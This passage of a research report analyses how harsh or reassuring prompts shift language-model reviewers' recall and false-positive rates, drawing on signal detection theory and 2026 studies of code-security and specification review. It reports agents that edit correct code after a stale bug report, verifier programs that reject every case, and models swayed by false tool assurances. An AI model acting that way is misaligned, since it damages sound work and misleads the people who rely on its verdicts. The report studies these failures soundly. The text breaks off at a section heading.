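# Adversarial framing of language-model reviewers: real defects found and false objections raised

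## Recall, false positives and the reviewer's threshold for objecting

A language-model reviewer is a language model that checks a piece of work, such as a code change, a proof or a plan, for defects. Adversarial framing is any instruction that casts the reviewer as a critic, an attacker or a skeptic, or that tells it to presume or hunt for defects. Developers write such instructions because models often approve work when simply asked to assess it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a post on using one model to grade the output of others, Overton's first grading prompt produced mostly generous scores. Most of the scores fell after he added three lines telling the model to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The lower scores alone do not show that the model became better at telling good work from bad, because it may only have become more likely to object.

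The difference matters most in teams of agents, where a reviewer must approve one model's work before other agents build on it. In *Colombo* (2026), a system of agents for research on optimization, the reviewer checks whether an argument supports its conclusion under the given assumptions. It returns specific issues to an orchestrating agent, which may then order a repair, a further test or a change of route. A separate agent tries to disprove claims, and the reviewer checks that each counterexample it produces satisfies the claim's assumptions and contradicts its conclusion.

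Both kinds of reviewer error harm such a team. When the reviewer passes false work, later work relies on the error; *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares the false lemmas that accumulate under a weak reviewer to a denial-of-service attack. When the reviewer objects to sound work, the author agent uses a round trying to repair it and may make it worse.

Adversarial framing takes at least six forms, and one prompt often combines several of them.

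- A role or temperament. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) opens with "You are an extremely skeptical mathematics professor."
- A default verdict of "wrong", or a tilt towards it. UW-Madison DSI's *Guide* to adversarial code review, a course handout, gives students a prompt with the line "Favor false positives over false negatives."
- An assertion that a defect exists. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) used one prompt for every function in its test, and the prompt included the words "It contains a bug."
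- A statement of stakes. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, warned some reviewers that "Failing to identify vulnerable code can result in a security breach".
- A search goal. In another prompt Shahriar and colleagues asked the reviewer to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines", where the reassuring version asked it to verify that the code followed them.
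- An order to dissent. *RedDebate* (2025) includes a "devil" agent with orders to "always disagree" with other agents' answers, right or wrong. A milder instruction in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) has one debater "take the opposing side to the central conclusion" of the previous message, but forbids it to invent facts.

A neutral prompt asks whether the work is sound without suggesting an answer. Shahriar and colleagues used the prompt "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable."

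### Counting objections

An objection is a reviewer's claim that the work has a defect. Four rates describe how a reviewer's objections line up with the truth. Recall is the share of defective items to which the reviewer objects. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items to which it objects. Precision is the share of objections that are right. The base rate is the share of reviewed items that really are defective. Recall and the false-positive rate describe the reviewer under a given prompt, but precision depends on the base rate $b$ as well:

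$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \cdot \text{recall}}{b \cdot \text{recall} + (1-b)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a team submits 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are defective. Under a neutral prompt, the reviewer has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it objects to 60 of the defective changes and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Under a harsh prompt, its recall rises to 80% and its false-positive rate to 25%, so it objects to 80 defective changes and 225 sound ones.

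| | Neutral prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 100 defective changes | 60 | 80 |
| Objections to the 900 sound changes | 90 | 225 |
| Precision | 40% | 26% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Threshold, c | 0.51 | −0.08 |

The harsh prompt finds 20 more defects but raises 135 more false alarms, nearly seven for each extra defect. Its recall is clearly better, but a developer who has to read all 305 objections might not consider it an improvement.

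Precision depends heavily on the base rate of defects. If half of the 1,000 changes were defective, precision would be 86% under the neutral prompt and 76% under the harsh one, a difference few people would mind. If only ten were defective, precision would be about 6% and 3%. A benchmark that pairs each defective item with a sound one has a base rate of 50%, so its precision figures are a poor guide to precision in a project where most changes are fine.

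The tradeoff between catching more defects and raising more false objections was known before harsh prompts became common. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code. They found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs. The team compared this to the tradeoff between precision and recall, and built a search procedure that let them choose a balance between the two.

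### Sensitivity and threshold

Recall and the false-positive rate both rose in the example, which could mean that the reviewer had become better or merely more willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes these possibilities. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a defect, and that the reviewer objects when this evidence exceeds its threshold. The amounts of evidence form one bell curve for sound items and another, further to the right, for defective items. Because the curves overlap, no threshold sorts the items perfectly.

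Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. The threshold (or criterion), c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A lower c means that the reviewer needs less evidence and objects more readily. Both follow from the two observed rates:

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

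$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\,]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. For the neutral prompt, z(0.60) is 0.25, which makes d′ 1.53 and c 0.51. For the harsh prompt, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which makes d′ 1.52 and c −0.08. Sensitivity hardly changed, while the threshold dropped by about 0.6. If the neutral reviewer's d′ stays the same and its threshold drops until recall reaches 80%, the signal-detection model predicts a false-positive rate of 24.4%, almost exactly what the harsh prompt produced. If the harsh prompt had reached 80% recall with a false-positive rate of 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.12, meaning the reviewer had become better at telling real defects from non-defects.

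For any adversarial prompt, then, the thing to establish is whether it raised sensitivity or only lowered the threshold.

A lower threshold is no fault in itself. Its best position depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of mistake costs. If $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false objection and $C_{miss}$ the cost of a missed defect, the cheapest threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{miss}}\right)$$

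With the example's base rate of 10%, the neutral prompt's threshold is about right if a missed defect is four times as bad as a false objection, and the harsh prompt's is about right if it is ten times as bad. The harsh prompt is the better of the two when a missed defect is more than 6.75 times as bad as a false objection. That may well be true for a payment system, but it probably isn't for the layout of an internal web page. Some developers prefer to cap the rate of false objections. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a reviewer built to reject as much invalid work as possible while keeping its rejections of valid work under a small fixed rate. If that cap were 10%, the harsh prompt would fail regardless of its recall.

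The formula also helps to sort the six forms of framing. An assertion that a defect exists is a claim about the base rate, and a reviewer that took it at face value would set b to 1 and object to everything. A statement of stakes is a claim about costs. A default verdict or an order to dissent changes the answer more or less directly. None of this is information about the work under review, so it's hard to see how it could raise d′ on its own. But a role, a warning or a search goal might lead the model to check steps it would otherwise have skipped, which can turn up more defects. This is the strongest argument for adversarial framing, and only measurement can show whether it holds.

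d′ has no finite value when recall or the false-positive rate is 0 or 1, because z is infinite at both. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of items before dividing, separately for defective and sound items. A reviewer that catches 50 defects out of 50 then has a recall of 50.5/51, or 0.990. The correction keeps d′ finite but makes it depend on the size of the test. A perfect record on 50 defective and 50 sound items gives a d′ of 4.67, while a perfect record on 20 of each gives 3.96.

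Both formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Reviewing is a different task, so the exact figures should not be carried over. But if the curve for sound work were 0.6 times as wide as the curve for defective work, a ratio in the range that Cacioli's instruction-tuned models suggest, a reviewer that lowered its threshold until its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 25% would lose about 0.24 of measured d′ without becoming any worse at telling the two apart. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's ability has changed.

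### Thresholds that move without a harsh prompt

Two 2026 studies apply these measures to language-model reviewers. In both, the reviewer's threshold for objecting shifted without any instruction to be stricter or more lenient.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations. In one item, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with a low price, good food and good service, and an assistant recommends one. The reviewer sees the candidates and excerpts from customer reviews, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Half of the recommendations met every criterion. The other half broke exactly one, and the reviewer could always see the excerpt that showed this. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had made its choice, which they call a procedural trace. The conditions ranged from no trace to an eight-step trace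 in which the assistant claimed to have re-examined the criterion that the bad recommendations broke.

A trace that confidently described careful checking made reviewers more suspicious. They caught about 99% of the bad recommendations with no trace and all of them with the longest, so recall had almost no room to rise. In the half of the experiment where the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described, the false-positive rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68 and c from −0.94 to −1.58. With recall so close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates, so its stability is weak evidence that reviewers were still as able to tell good recommendations from bad. The rise in false positives does not depend on that correction.

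The effect differed greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of the good recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest trace. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 points, with no statistically significant trend. When Chen and colleagues labelled each excerpt with the name of its restaurant, the odds of a wrongful rejection fell to about a third of their previous level, though false positives in the three other models still rose with the length of the trace. The researchers calculated that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, a detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

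Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, of which human annotators had judged 929 sound and 929 faulty. Before each solution, they placed a finished exchange in which the same model had audited and then repaired a solution to a different problem. The control was an exchange of the same length without auditing. Compared with the control, the audit-and-repair exchange lowered the false-positive rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

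With the earlier exchange, the reviewer's threshold for objecting (c) rose in all 15 combinations, and in 13 the rise survived a correction for multiple tests. No change in discrimination (d′) survived, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. The reviewers had become more lenient, which helped on this task because they had been objecting too often. The fall in false positives outweighed a small loss of recall.

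In the same study, the effect of framing varied between models, so results from one model may not generalize to others. As a preliminary check, Mazaheri and Mazaheri explicitly prompted each candidate model to be strict and, separately, to be lenient. The strict prompt raised the false-positive rate of Qwen3.6-35B by 12.28 points. The lenient prompt told the reviewer that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers draw more criticism for false reports than for misses. It cut the rate by 13.93 points on Ministral-3-14B, but by only 1.76 points on Qwen3.6-35B, too little to distinguish from zero. Two Gemma models barely responded to any of the framings, and the researchers left them out of the main experiment.

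### Clean controls and right-reason detection

None of these measures can be computed from a test that contains only defective work. Such a test yields recall, but a reviewer can reach perfect recall by objecting to everything. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection*, every function had a bug and the model was told so in the prompt. This fairly tests whether a model can explain a bug it knows is there, but it doesn't measure how often the same model, given the same prompt, would report a bug in a function that had none. Shahriar and colleagues had the same limitation in part of their data. Their Java and Python sets contain only vulnerable code, so they could compute recall but not a false-positive rate. Their C and C++ set has 435 vulnerable snippets and 435 benign counterparts, so it supports both.

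Some reviewers reject all work, good or bad. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models write programs to check agents' work, and the programs that rejected every case accounted for between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's rejections of good work in the main set of records. Each of these programs would have earned a perfect score on a test made up only of bad work.

False objections can be measured with clean controls, which are sound items matched to defective ones. If the sound items are shorter or simpler, a reviewer can look discerning just by noticing that difference. A benchmark of trading backtests includes such controls, and the same method works on agents that repair code. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers fixed a bug before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report anyway. The right response was to change nothing, but the agents acted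 on the report and edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5, the best of them, left the code alone in only 40% of runs.

Even a large change in verdicts is hard to interpret when the correct verdicts are unknown. Overton had GPT-OSS-120B score explanations written by four models, using each of his two prompts. The harsh prompt lowered most of the averages and spread the scores more widely, which he took as a sign of sharper distinctions. The largest drop was in the coherence score for GPT-OSS-120B's own explanations, which fell from 4.86 to 3.63 out of 5. Nobody had established how coherent those explanations were, so the experiment can't show whether the harsh prompt made the scores more or less accurate.

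False-positive counts also depend on whether the clean controls are labelled correctly. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined 50 of Ministral-3-14B's false positives. A single reader judged 41 to be plainly wrong, eight to be defensible on a stricter reading of the solution, and one to be a probable mistake by the annotators. So roughly one in six had some merit. A prompt that tells the reviewer to be exacting would presumably produce more of the defensible objections, and part of the measured rise in false positives would then come from a stricter standard.

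Even with clean controls, the ordinary count includes a catch when a reviewer objects to a defective item for a reason unrelated to its defect. A reviewer that raises baseless objections to a quarter of sound changes will very likely raise them to defective ones too. Right-reason detection avoids this error by counting an objection to defective work only if it names the actual defect.

How often a correct rejection rests on a sound reason depends on the reviewer. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, two other models checked the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% named the real defect. Reviewers that rejected too often lost the most detections in this check. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each lost eight or nine because of false technical claims. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of rejections of bad recommendations cited the criterion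 that had actually been broken. In the weakest pairing in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where a critic judged another model's answers, between 30% and 75% of the critic's correct rejections, depending on the format, were "lucky", meaning it had not done the work that would justify them.

### Which outcome counts as positive

Papers differ on whether "positive" means an objection or an approval, and the choice swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". This report, like Chen and colleagues, always counts an objection as positive, so a false positive is an objection to sound work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, label correct code 1, so in their terms rejecting correct code is a false negative. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats agreement with the proposed answer as positive, so an invented objection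 is also a false negative there. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the "true negative rate" is the share of invalid work that the reviewer rejects, which this report calls recall. The Wisconsin course prompt, "Favor false positives over false negatives", is meant to produce more objections, but under Jin and Chen's definitions it would mean letting bugs through.

In signal detection theory, a "conservative" observer has a high threshold and reports a signal only when the evidence is strong. A conservative reviewer in that sense rarely objects and is lenient towards the author, though most programmers would take the phrase to mean a strict reviewer.

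## Finding security flaws in code: alarming against reassuring instructions

A lower threshold for reporting flaws is easiest to justify in security review, because a missed vulnerability may do far more harm than a false alarm that takes up a developer's time. Shahriar and colleagues asked whether alarming instructions do more than lower this threshold. They gave eight models the same code with alarming, reassuring and neutral instructions and compared the verdicts.

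### Five instructions for the same code

For C and C++, the researchers used PrimeVul, a dataset that pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version. The 435 patched functions serve as clean controls, and they make a strict test because a patch may add only a single check. The Java and Python sets contain 1,242 and 970 vulnerable snippets, respectively, and measure only recall.

The eight reviewers were three commercial models (GPT 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and five open models (Mistral Small 3, Qwen3 Coder Next, DeepSeek V3.1, LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Maverick). A fixed system instruction gave each model the role of security reviewer, so even the neutral condition included this mild framing. Each model then received an instruction, the code and an answer format. The answer had to consist of a yes-or-no verdict, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of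 at most ten words, with no text allowed before it.

Only the instruction changed, and it had five versions. One was a neutral request. Two others put a statement of stakes before that request. The alarming statement was a warning that a missed vulnerability can lead to a security breach, and the reassuring one began "Correctly identifying safe code keeps the development pipeline running smoothly". The last two changed the task itself. The model had to look for violations of secure coding guidelines in the alarming version, and to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" in the reassuring one.

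### Recall and false positives rose together

Every model flagged more of the vulnerable code under the alarming instruction than under its reassuring counterpart, in all three languages. In C and C++, the average gap in recall was 25.15 points for the stakes pair and 19.62 points for the task pair. The averages were 20.6 and 17.3 points in Java, and 21.3 and 12.1 points in Python. On a test with only vulnerable code, the alarming instructions would have looked like a large improvement.

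The results on the patched functions are evidence against that reading. The average gap in false positives was 26.07 points for the stakes pair and 18.30 for the task pair, almost the same as the gaps in recall. The table shows the gaps for the three commercial models, each calculated as the rate under the alarming instruction minus the rate under the reassuring one, in percentage points.

| Model | Stakes: recall | Stakes: false positives | Task: recall | Task: false positives |
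|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21.48 | +21.69 | +11.49 | +13.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.59 | +18.66 | +16.89 | +23.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.89 | +20.60 | +5.56 | +7.60 |

In all six comparisons the false-positive rate moved further than recall did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came off worst.

Every recall gap from framing was statistically significant in a paired test. The gaps remained when the researchers ran seven of the models three more times on a smaller set of 180 vulnerable and 180 benign functions, and again when they set the sampling temperature to zero.

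### The utility index

A gap between two slanted instructions doesn't show whether either is better than a neutral one. For that, Shahriar and colleagues defined a utility index, which is the rise in recall over the neutral prompt minus the rise in false positives:

$$UI = (R_p - R_0) - (FPR_p - FPR_0)$$

Here $p$ is the alarming or the reassuring instruction and 0 is the neutral prompt. If both instructions raise recall, the index uses the better result. If neither does, the index is undefined.

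Across eight models and two pairs of instructions, only one of the sixteen index values was positive, for LLaMA 3.3 on the task pair. When the instruction was to identify violations, the model's recall rose from 52.18% to 68.05% and its false-positive rate from 49.43% to 64.06%, which gives an index of +1.24. The model flagged about 69 more vulnerable functions and 64 more patched ones. This small surplus depends on the test having equal numbers of each. Among 1,000 code changes of which 100 are defective, the same rates would yield 16 more vulnerabilities found and about 132 more false objections.

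None of the other models reached a positive index. On the stakes pair, LLaMA 4, LLaMA 3.3, Mistral Small 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found fewer vulnerabilities with either statement than under the neutral prompt, so the index is undefined for them. In all other cases recall rose, but false positives rose more. This was a likely result for GPT 5.2, for example, because under the neutral prompt it already flagged 90.09% of the vulnerable functions and 85.98% of the patched ones, which left more patched functions than vulnerable ones to flag. The instruction to identify violations raised the rates to 94.21% and 93.30%, an index of −3.20.

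The index keeps only the better instruction of each pair, so it can make the alarming one look better than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6's value of −2.49 on the task pair comes from the reassuring instruction. The alarming instruction raised the model's recall by 19 points and its false positives by 28, which would give an index of about −9.

The index also has no value for the clearest gain from an alarming instruction in the experiment. After the warning about a security breach, Mistral Small 3's recall barely changed, from 81.59% to 80.60%, while its false-positive rate fell from 83.06% to 69.86%, and its sensitivity (d′) rose from −0.06 to 0.34. Oddly, the warning made the model less ready to object. One such result among sixteen could well be chance, and I would not build a prompt on it, but it is the only sign in this data that stating the stakes might improve a reviewer's judgment. In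 thirteen of the sixteen combinations of model and alarming instruction, including all six for the commercial models, the balance of recall against false positives was worse than under the neutral prompt.

### What reassurance removed and what alarm added

Compared with the neutral prompt, the statement about a smoothly running pipeline lowered recall by an average of 25.38 points, while the warning about a breach lowered it by an average of 0.23. The warning's effect ranged from a rise of 7.68 points in DeepSeek V3.1 to a fall of 6.66 in LLaMA 3.3, but it didn't lead any model to find many more vulnerabilities.

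Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate vulnerability detection with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds nothing new, whereas they don't usually consider the consequences of delay. A ceiling effect would be a simpler explanation for GPT 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 4, which all caught over 90% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt. It doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Coder Next, which caught only 33% and 39% and had plenty of room to improve.

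The two statements describe different harms, one from false alarms and the other from missed flaws. The researchers nevertheless present them as gain and loss versions of the same choice, and treat the change in verdicts as a cognitive bias. A reviewer that believed the reassuring statement would have a reason to raise its threshold for reporting a flaw, so the direction of the change is defensible, but its size is harder to defend. LLaMA 3.3 went from catching 52% of the vulnerable functions to catching 11% because of a remark about pipeline delays.

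The task pair showed the opposite pattern. Asking the model to verify compliance lowered recall by only 3.51 points on average, while asking it to identify violations raised recall by 16.11. In DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the request to verify compliance raised recall above the neutral level. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that searching for violations makes models find vulnerabilities they would otherwise miss. Recall supports this, but asking for violations also raised the average false-positive rate by about 20 points. With that instruction, Qwen3 Coder Next objected to 76% of vulnerable and 75% of patched functions, up from 39% and 38%.

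Some of the false positives may be real guideline violations, because a function can break a secure-coding guideline without being exploitable. The evaluation counts a report of such a violation in a patched function as a false positive. The researchers concede that checking for adherence and looking for violations are different tasks.

So reassurance suppresses more than alarm adds for statements of stakes, but not for the task pair. With both pairs averaged, reassurance accounted for most of the gap in six of the eight models, all except DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Coder Next.

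Telling the reviewer that a flaw exists, or probably exists, had mixed results. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) told six models that a particular type of flaw was present. Five of them changed their detection rate by less than three points, because they already flagged over 95% of the vulnerable files. Shahriar and colleagues made a milder claim, that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Compared with the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall on vulnerable functions rose by 16 points and its false positives by 20, while GPT 5.2's recall fell by 9 points.

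### Sensitivity and threshold in two models

The appendix to *Words Speak Louder Than Code* gives the full rates for LLaMA 3.3 and GPT 5.2, from which d′ and c can be calculated. It gives two values for GPT 5.2's recall under neutral framing. The table uses 90.09%, which agrees with the published utility indices.

| Model and instruction | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
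| LLaMA 3.3, neutral | 52.18% | 49.43% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3, stakes, reassuring | 10.57% | 6.90% | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA 3.3, stakes, alarming | 45.52% | 43.65% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA 3.3, task, reassuring | 38.39% | 38.39% | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA 3.3, task, alarming | 68.05% | 64.06% | 0.11 | −0.41 |
| GPT 5.2, neutral | 90.09% | 85.98% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| GPT 5.2, stakes, reassuring | 69.05% | 67.05% | 0.06 | −0.47 |
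| GPT 5.2, stakes, alarming | 90.53% | 88.74% | 0.10 | −1.26 |
| GPT 5.2, task, reassuring | 82.72% | 79.49% | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| GPT 5.2, task, alarming | 94.21% | 93.30% | 0.07 | −1.54 |

The instructions moved LLaMA 3.3's threshold by 1.78 and GPT 5.2's by 1.07. Sensitivity (d′) stayed between 0 and 0.23. With 435 functions of each kind, its standard error is about 0.1, so the differences between rows could be due to chance. Neither alarming instruction made either model measurably better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

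Neither model was good at finding the flaws to begin with, though. With a d′ of 0.2 and the best possible threshold, a reviewer would judge about 54% of these functions correctly. This limits what the study's main evidence can show. Shahriar and colleagues fitted a line through 48 results, which also cover cues about the author and about earlier verdicts, and found that the false-positive rate moved by 0.994 points for each point of recall. They compare the cues to a volume knob that makes a model more or less willing to say "vulnerable". But a reviewer that cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code will produce a slope of one whatever moves its threshold. A reviewer with a d′ of about 1.5, like the one in the worked example earlier, gains 20 points of recall and 15 points of false positives from a lower threshold alone. The slope therefore reflects the models' weak sensitivity on this test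 as much as the nature of the cues.

The reviewers' sensitivity was low enough to leave a lot of room for improvement, but alarming instructions didn't improve it. No instruction may have been able to help much on this test, because the reviewers saw only single functions, and whether a function is vulnerable sometimes depends on what its callers guarantee. The researchers list this restriction among their limitations. The experiment is strong evidence that alarming wording doesn't help a reviewer that is close to guessing, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer that can already tell sound code from defective code most of the time.

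### Objections that name the wrong flaw

Shahriar and colleagues read the models' explanations to see why verdicts changed, but they give a detailed count for only one test. In that test, the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's Project Zero team. This made most models less likely to call code vulnerable, but it made GPT 5.2 more likely to. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict to "vulnerable" on nine vulnerable functions that it had passed both under the neutral prompt and when the prompt named a junior developer as the author. Its explanations identified the real flaw in two of these functions, were partly right for two more, and were clearly wrong for the other five.

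One of the nine functions crashes if a set of attribute names contains duplicates, because nothing checks the input first. GPT 5.2 had called the function safe. When prompted to be suspicious, it called the function vulnerable, but it reported a dangling pointer that does not exist. An ordinary count includes this as a detected vulnerability. If only detections made for the right reason counted, only two of the nine would certainly qualify.

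This evidence covers only nine functions, and the cue was not an alarming instruction. The researchers report the same habit in all eight models but give no counts for the other models. The ten-word limit on explanations also makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer misunderstood the code or described a real problem badly. Even so, one would expect this pattern from a lower threshold with no gain in sensitivity, and it suggests that some of the 16 points of recall from the search for violations were correct by chance.

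### Which flaws the wording affected most

Shahriar and colleagues sorted the fourteen most common classes of flaw into two groups. Some, such as an out-of-bounds write or a double free, often have a recognizable surface pattern. Others, such as a division by zero or a use of memory after its release, require the reviewer to follow values and object lifetimes through the function. Two of the researchers sorted the classes independently and disagreed only on the race condition, which they settled by discussion.

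On the task pair, the average recall gap was 23.23 points for flaws that require reasoning and 18.00 points for flaws with a surface pattern. Reachable assertions, where an attacker can trigger a check that stops the program, had the largest gap, at 30.00 points, and out-of-bounds writes had the smallest, at 11.79. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of flaws to a ceiling effect. Under the neutral prompt, four of the models caught 90.79% of the flaws with a surface pattern and 79.16% of those that require reasoning. Asking for violations raised recall by 4.24 points on surface-pattern flaws and 11.16 points on reasoning flaws.

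The distinction nearly disappeared on the stakes pair, where the gaps were 24.81 and 25.72 points. The reassuring statement made models pass even flaws with an obvious pattern. The order of the classes also changed between the pairs; for example, integer overflow had the smallest gap of all fourteen on the stakes pair and the fourth largest on the task pair.

Alarming instructions raised recall most for subtle flaws, but that alone doesn't make them the better choice for finding such flaws. The breakdown by class covers only recall, so it doesn't show whether false positives rose just as fast on the patched versions of the same functions. The overall results suggest that they did.

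### False claims that the code has passed a check

Reassurance can also be a claim about the code itself. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, tested this on code smells, which are design weaknesses, such as an overlong method, that make code hard to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. In one condition, the prompt said that the code "already passed a static analysis tool with 0 warnings" and that the smell was "definitely absent". Static analysis checks code for problems without running it. This reassurance was false for the code that contained smells. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, reviewed 175 samples for each of four smells.

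Under the false claim about a tool, recall was between 0.00 and 0.18 for all eight combinations of model and code smell. Llama 3.1's recall for overlong methods fell from 0.50 under the neutral prompt to 0.04. The claim about a tool lowered recall more than a claim that the user was confident. When the prompt instead said that the user was "100% confident" that the code was clean, Llama 3.1 still found half of the overlong methods.

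Besides making a false claim, the prompt asked the reviewer to assign the severity "none" to match the tool's results, so part of the fall in recall is obedience. Fahad and colleagues give no false-positive rates, although most of their samples were clean. Their other figures do allow an estimate for feature envy, the smell of a method that relies too heavily on another class. With the false claim, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the verdict "none" to all 175 samples in the test for this smell, which changed its verdict on 72.57% of them. If the comparison was with the neutral prompt, as the design implies, the model had originally objected to 127 samples. The whole dataset has only 42 samples with this smell, so at least 85 of those objections were false, and the false claim removed more false objections than real detections.

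### Newer models that reason before they answer

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, took vulnerable and patched functions from the same source as *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, but asked the models to reason step by step, with no ten-word limit. This helps test whether the reviewers in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* did badly because they had to give a verdict at once. Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

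Reasoning by itself seems to have much the same effect as an alarming instruction. In a plain audit, DeepSeek's flash model with its reasoning mode off found 45% of the vulnerable functions and objected to about 27% of the patched ones. With the mode on, it found 78% and objected to about 60%. In both cases d′ was roughly 0.5, while c fell from about 0.4 to −0.5. That d′ is higher than any for LLaMA 3.3 or GPT 5.2, but the comparison is loose because Liu and Gao kept only shorter functions and flaws that might be visible within a single function.

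Their main experiment varied notes from an analysis tool, not the tone of the instruction. The notes described the checks that protect each risky operation in the function. A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and pointed to a specific line. A false alarm claimed that a patched function lacked a check that it had. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

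False assurances cut detection of vulnerable functions by 19 points in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 14 in Qwen3.7-flash and by 13 in Qwen3.7-max. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy on patched functions in any of the eleven configurations, and in some they raised it. With reasoning mode off, DeepSeek's flash model cleared 67% of the patched functions when the notes were true and 79% when the notes contained a false alarm.

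A change in threshold alone cannot explain that last result, because an alarm that lowered the threshold would have produced more objections to patched code. Liu and Gao think the alarm prompted the model to look for the missing check, which it then found, whereas an assurance gave it a reason to stop looking. Consistent with this, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could refute most of the assurances but usually hadn't tried. However, Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and neither kind of note affected Kimi K2.6, which objected to most functions anyway.

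This qualifies the volume-knob comparison. A warning about breaches gives a reviewer nothing to check, so it can only change how readily the reviewer objects. A reviewer can test a claim that a particular line lacks a particular check, and may find that the claim is false. But specific notes did not make the reviewers much better at finding real flaws. Showing them every true note raised accuracy by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

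Liu and Gao also tried to make the reviewers more skeptical of the tool. Rewording its assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions where they developed the idea. On held-out functions, the gain shrank to 7 points, from 38% to 45%, and was no longer significant. It worked better to have a separate call check each claim against the code and pass the refuted ones to the reviewer. On 300 new pairs, this raised the detection rate of DeepSeek's flash model from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For Qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

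## Checking code against its specification: asking for reasons and a fix

The reviewers that Shahriar and colleagues tested could barely tell vulnerable code from patched code, so we can learn little from their experiment about a reviewer that is good at its task. Jin and Chen gave reviewers an easier task, asking five models whether short Python programs did what a written description required. GPT-4o's sensitivity (d′) was above 2 on the two larger sets of programs, about ten times that of GPT 5.2 in the security experiment.

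The study is relevant here because its longer prompts direct the model's effort towards faults, although none of the prompts tells the model to be harsh, skeptical or suspicious. The longest one asks for reasons and a repair only if the model answers "no".

### Three prompts, none of them harsh

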